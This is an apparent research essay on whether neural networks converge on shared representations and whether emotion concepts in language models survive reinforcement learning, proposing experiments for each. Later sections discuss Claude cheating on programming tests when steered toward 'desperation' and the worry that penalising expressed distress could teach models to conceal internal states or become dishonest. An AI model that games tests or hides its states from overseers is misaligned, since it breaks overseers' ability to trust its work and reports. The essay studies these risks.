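The researchers find each input's k nearest neighbours in both models and calculate the fraction that the models share. Suppose k is 3 and the input is a photograph of a funeral. If one model's neighbours are a cemetery, a church and a crying man, and the other's are a cemetery, a church and a wedding, the score for this photograph is 2/3. The average over all inputs measures how well the models agree.

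Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks represented images more similarly to each other. They also compared language models with vision models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely the captions it represented as similar matched the pictures a vision model represented as similar.

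"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives two explanations, both involving scale, for why different networks may develop similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, because each task adds requirements. If there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it, so different large networks may arrive at the same one.

A high score does not show that the models have similar neurons. Rotating all of a model's activations leaves every similarity K unchanged, so two models could get a perfect score even if one had a fear neuron and the other represented fear across thousands of neurons. Huh and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Dravid and colleagues, who found "Rosetta Neurons" that respond to the same patterns in a range of vision models. But this does not establish whether language models will share emotion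 neurons.

What each kind of data contains may also limit convergence. Huh and colleagues point out that touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour. A photograph of a crying woman may not show whether she is grieving or relieved, while a story can say which. Vision and language models might therefore develop similar representations of chairs long before they do so for emotions.

A later paper, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), separates local structure, such as which inputs are neighbours, from global structure across all inputs. It reports that vision and language models agree on both, even after the scores are calibrated, and that this agreement generally increases with model capacity. This supports the original claim, but *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence as largely unexplored in models that predict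 the effects of actions. A network that represents goals would need to make such predictions.

Even if neural networks converged completely on the same model of the world, they would not necessarily share goals. Two chess players can understand a position the same way while one tries to win and the other tries to let her young son win. Convergence is therefore a better reason to expect similar concepts of fear or victory than similar preferences about them.

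Researchers could compare how models from different developers group a set of emotional scenes. If more capable models grouped the scenes more similarly by topic but less similarly by emotion, the general trend towards convergence would not extend to emotions.

### Readability may rise and then fall

More capable models may also form concepts that people lack. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (2019) attributes this conjecture to Olah, who then led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of networks. Hubinger stresses that the post is his own interpretation.

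According to the conjecture, very simple models are easy to read. Somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on muddled substitutes. Concepts then become clearer as models improve, up to roughly human-level performance. Beyond that point, the concepts remain clear but become increasingly alien to people.

Olah's evidence for the rising part of the curve was that InceptionV1, an image network, was easier to interpret than the older and less accurate AlexNet. But InceptionV1 has far fewer weights than AlexNet, so this comparison supports a link between interpretability and capability or design, rather than size. The conjecture must also distinguish neurons from features. Language models can do much more than either image network, but their neurons are often polysemantic, so if their concepts are clearer, this probably shows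 in directions in activation space rather than in individual neurons.

AlphaZero's unfamiliar chess concepts are some evidence for the final decline in the curve, but people may learn to read such concepts by studying examples, as the grandmasters tried to do. Hubinger suggests that the decline may occur only because the reader is limited to human abilities. A reader with AI assistance might still understand the network.

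As models grow, their emotion concepts may stay recognizable to people longer than most of their other concepts, because a model of human writing has to predict people who think in terms of anger and grief. But a larger model could also add finer emotion concepts of its own. For example, a model trained on millions of complaints might represent a particular mixture of politeness and fury that English has no word for, and researchers who searched only for 171 familiar emotions would miss it.

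Researchers could test the conjecture by writing one-sentence descriptions of features from increasingly capable models, then asking people to use them to predict which new texts will activate each feature. If the conjecture is right, the predictions should become more accurate until models reach about human-level performance, then less accurate. The conjecture would be wrong if accuracy fell steadily from long before that point, or kept rising in areas where the models were far better than people.

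### Emotions after more reinforcement learning

Sofroniew and colleagues think models learn emotion concepts because these help them predict human writing. For example, a frustrated customer will phrase a reply differently from a satisfied one. When developers later train the model to act as an assistant, they cannot specify what it should do in every situation, so the model fills the gaps with what it has learned about people. If this is right, larger models should keep these concepts and perhaps refine them, as long as predicting people remains useful.

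Reinforcement learning may weaken this argument because it rewards results, such as a program that passes its tests, rather than accurate predictions of what people write. This training could strengthen a concept that affects the results or change its role. It wouldn't specifically remove concepts that have no effect on the results, though other changes it makes could damage them.

The reward-hacking experiments on Claude suggest how this might happen. If developers rewarded every program that passed its tests, training would reinforce whatever led the model to cheat, possibly including its representation of desperation, whereas reliably catching and penalising cheating would discourage it. The effect of more reinforcement learning may therefore depend on what developers reward as well as on the amount of training.

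Claude's emotion representations are similar before and after post-training, which is some evidence that they survive further training. But the comparison covers only two stages of one model, and it does not show what much longer reinforcement learning would do. An agent that learned only by playing Sokoban would have no human text from which to learn about fear or hope. It might have a signal that tracks whether a level is going well, but calling that signal "hope" would only be an analogy.

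Researchers could save copies of a model throughout a long period of reinforcement learning and repeat the Tylenol and steering tests on each copy. Suppose the "afraid" vector still became more active at higher doses, but adding it no longer affected the model's decisions. The model would have kept its concept of fear, but its behaviour would no longer depend on that concept in the same way. This would be evidence against the view that functional emotions will persist simply because the concepts do.

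The claim that human text shapes these emotions is also testable. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest adding more examples to the pretraining data of people, and perhaps AI characters, responding to adversity with resilience. If adding the "desperate" vector made a model trained on these examples cheat as readily as one trained without them, the examples would matter less than Sofroniew and colleagues suppose.

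### Could training teach models to hide emotions?

Developers might penalise a model for expressing distress. Sofroniew and colleagues worry that this could teach the model to conceal its internal processes without reducing the negative emotion representations. They also suggest that this concealment could spread to other kinds of secrecy or dishonesty. Ngo and colleagues cite a similar case, in which language models fine-tuned to write insecure code began to behave harmfully in unrelated ways.

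A simple model shows why concealment might be the easier solution. Suppose the amount of distress in a reply is

expressed distress = w × a

where a is the activation of a distress representation and w is how strongly it affects the reply's tone. If a is 4 and w is 0.5, the expressed distress is 2. Training can reduce this to zero by reducing either number to zero. But the model may also need a to understand distressed users and write about unhappy characters, so removing it would make the model worse at other tasks. Reducing w would leave those abilities intact, along with any influence that a has on decisions.

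Claude cheated while sounding composed under "desperate" steering, which shows that tone and behaviour can diverge, but not that penalising distress would cause them to. Training might reduce distress-related activation only when the assistant is working on its own task, and leave it available for reading about other people. Post-training lowered arousal in Claude, but this could reflect calmer writing rather than a calmer response to the situation.

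The claim that a model that learns to hide distress will become generally dishonest is even more speculative. A nurse who learns to stay composed in front of patients does not usually become a liar. A model might likewise learn that composure is appropriate at work without learning to deceive people. Much could depend on how developers train it. Penalising a model for truthfully reporting that it has failed a task seems more likely to encourage dishonesty than asking it to report the failure calmly.

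Soligo and colleagues have proposed fine-tuning models to produce fewer distressed replies, so researchers could test the worry on real models. They could train one copy to express less distress and another on similar material that doesn't discourage distress, then give both impossible programming tasks and ask them about their own mistakes. The worry would be largely mistaken if the first copy expressed less distress, had weaker "desperate" activations, cheated less, and remained just as honest.

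If the activations fell but the model cheated as often as before, the old vector might have stopped detecting the representation. To rule this out, researchers would need to recompute the vector from stories processed by the newly trained model.
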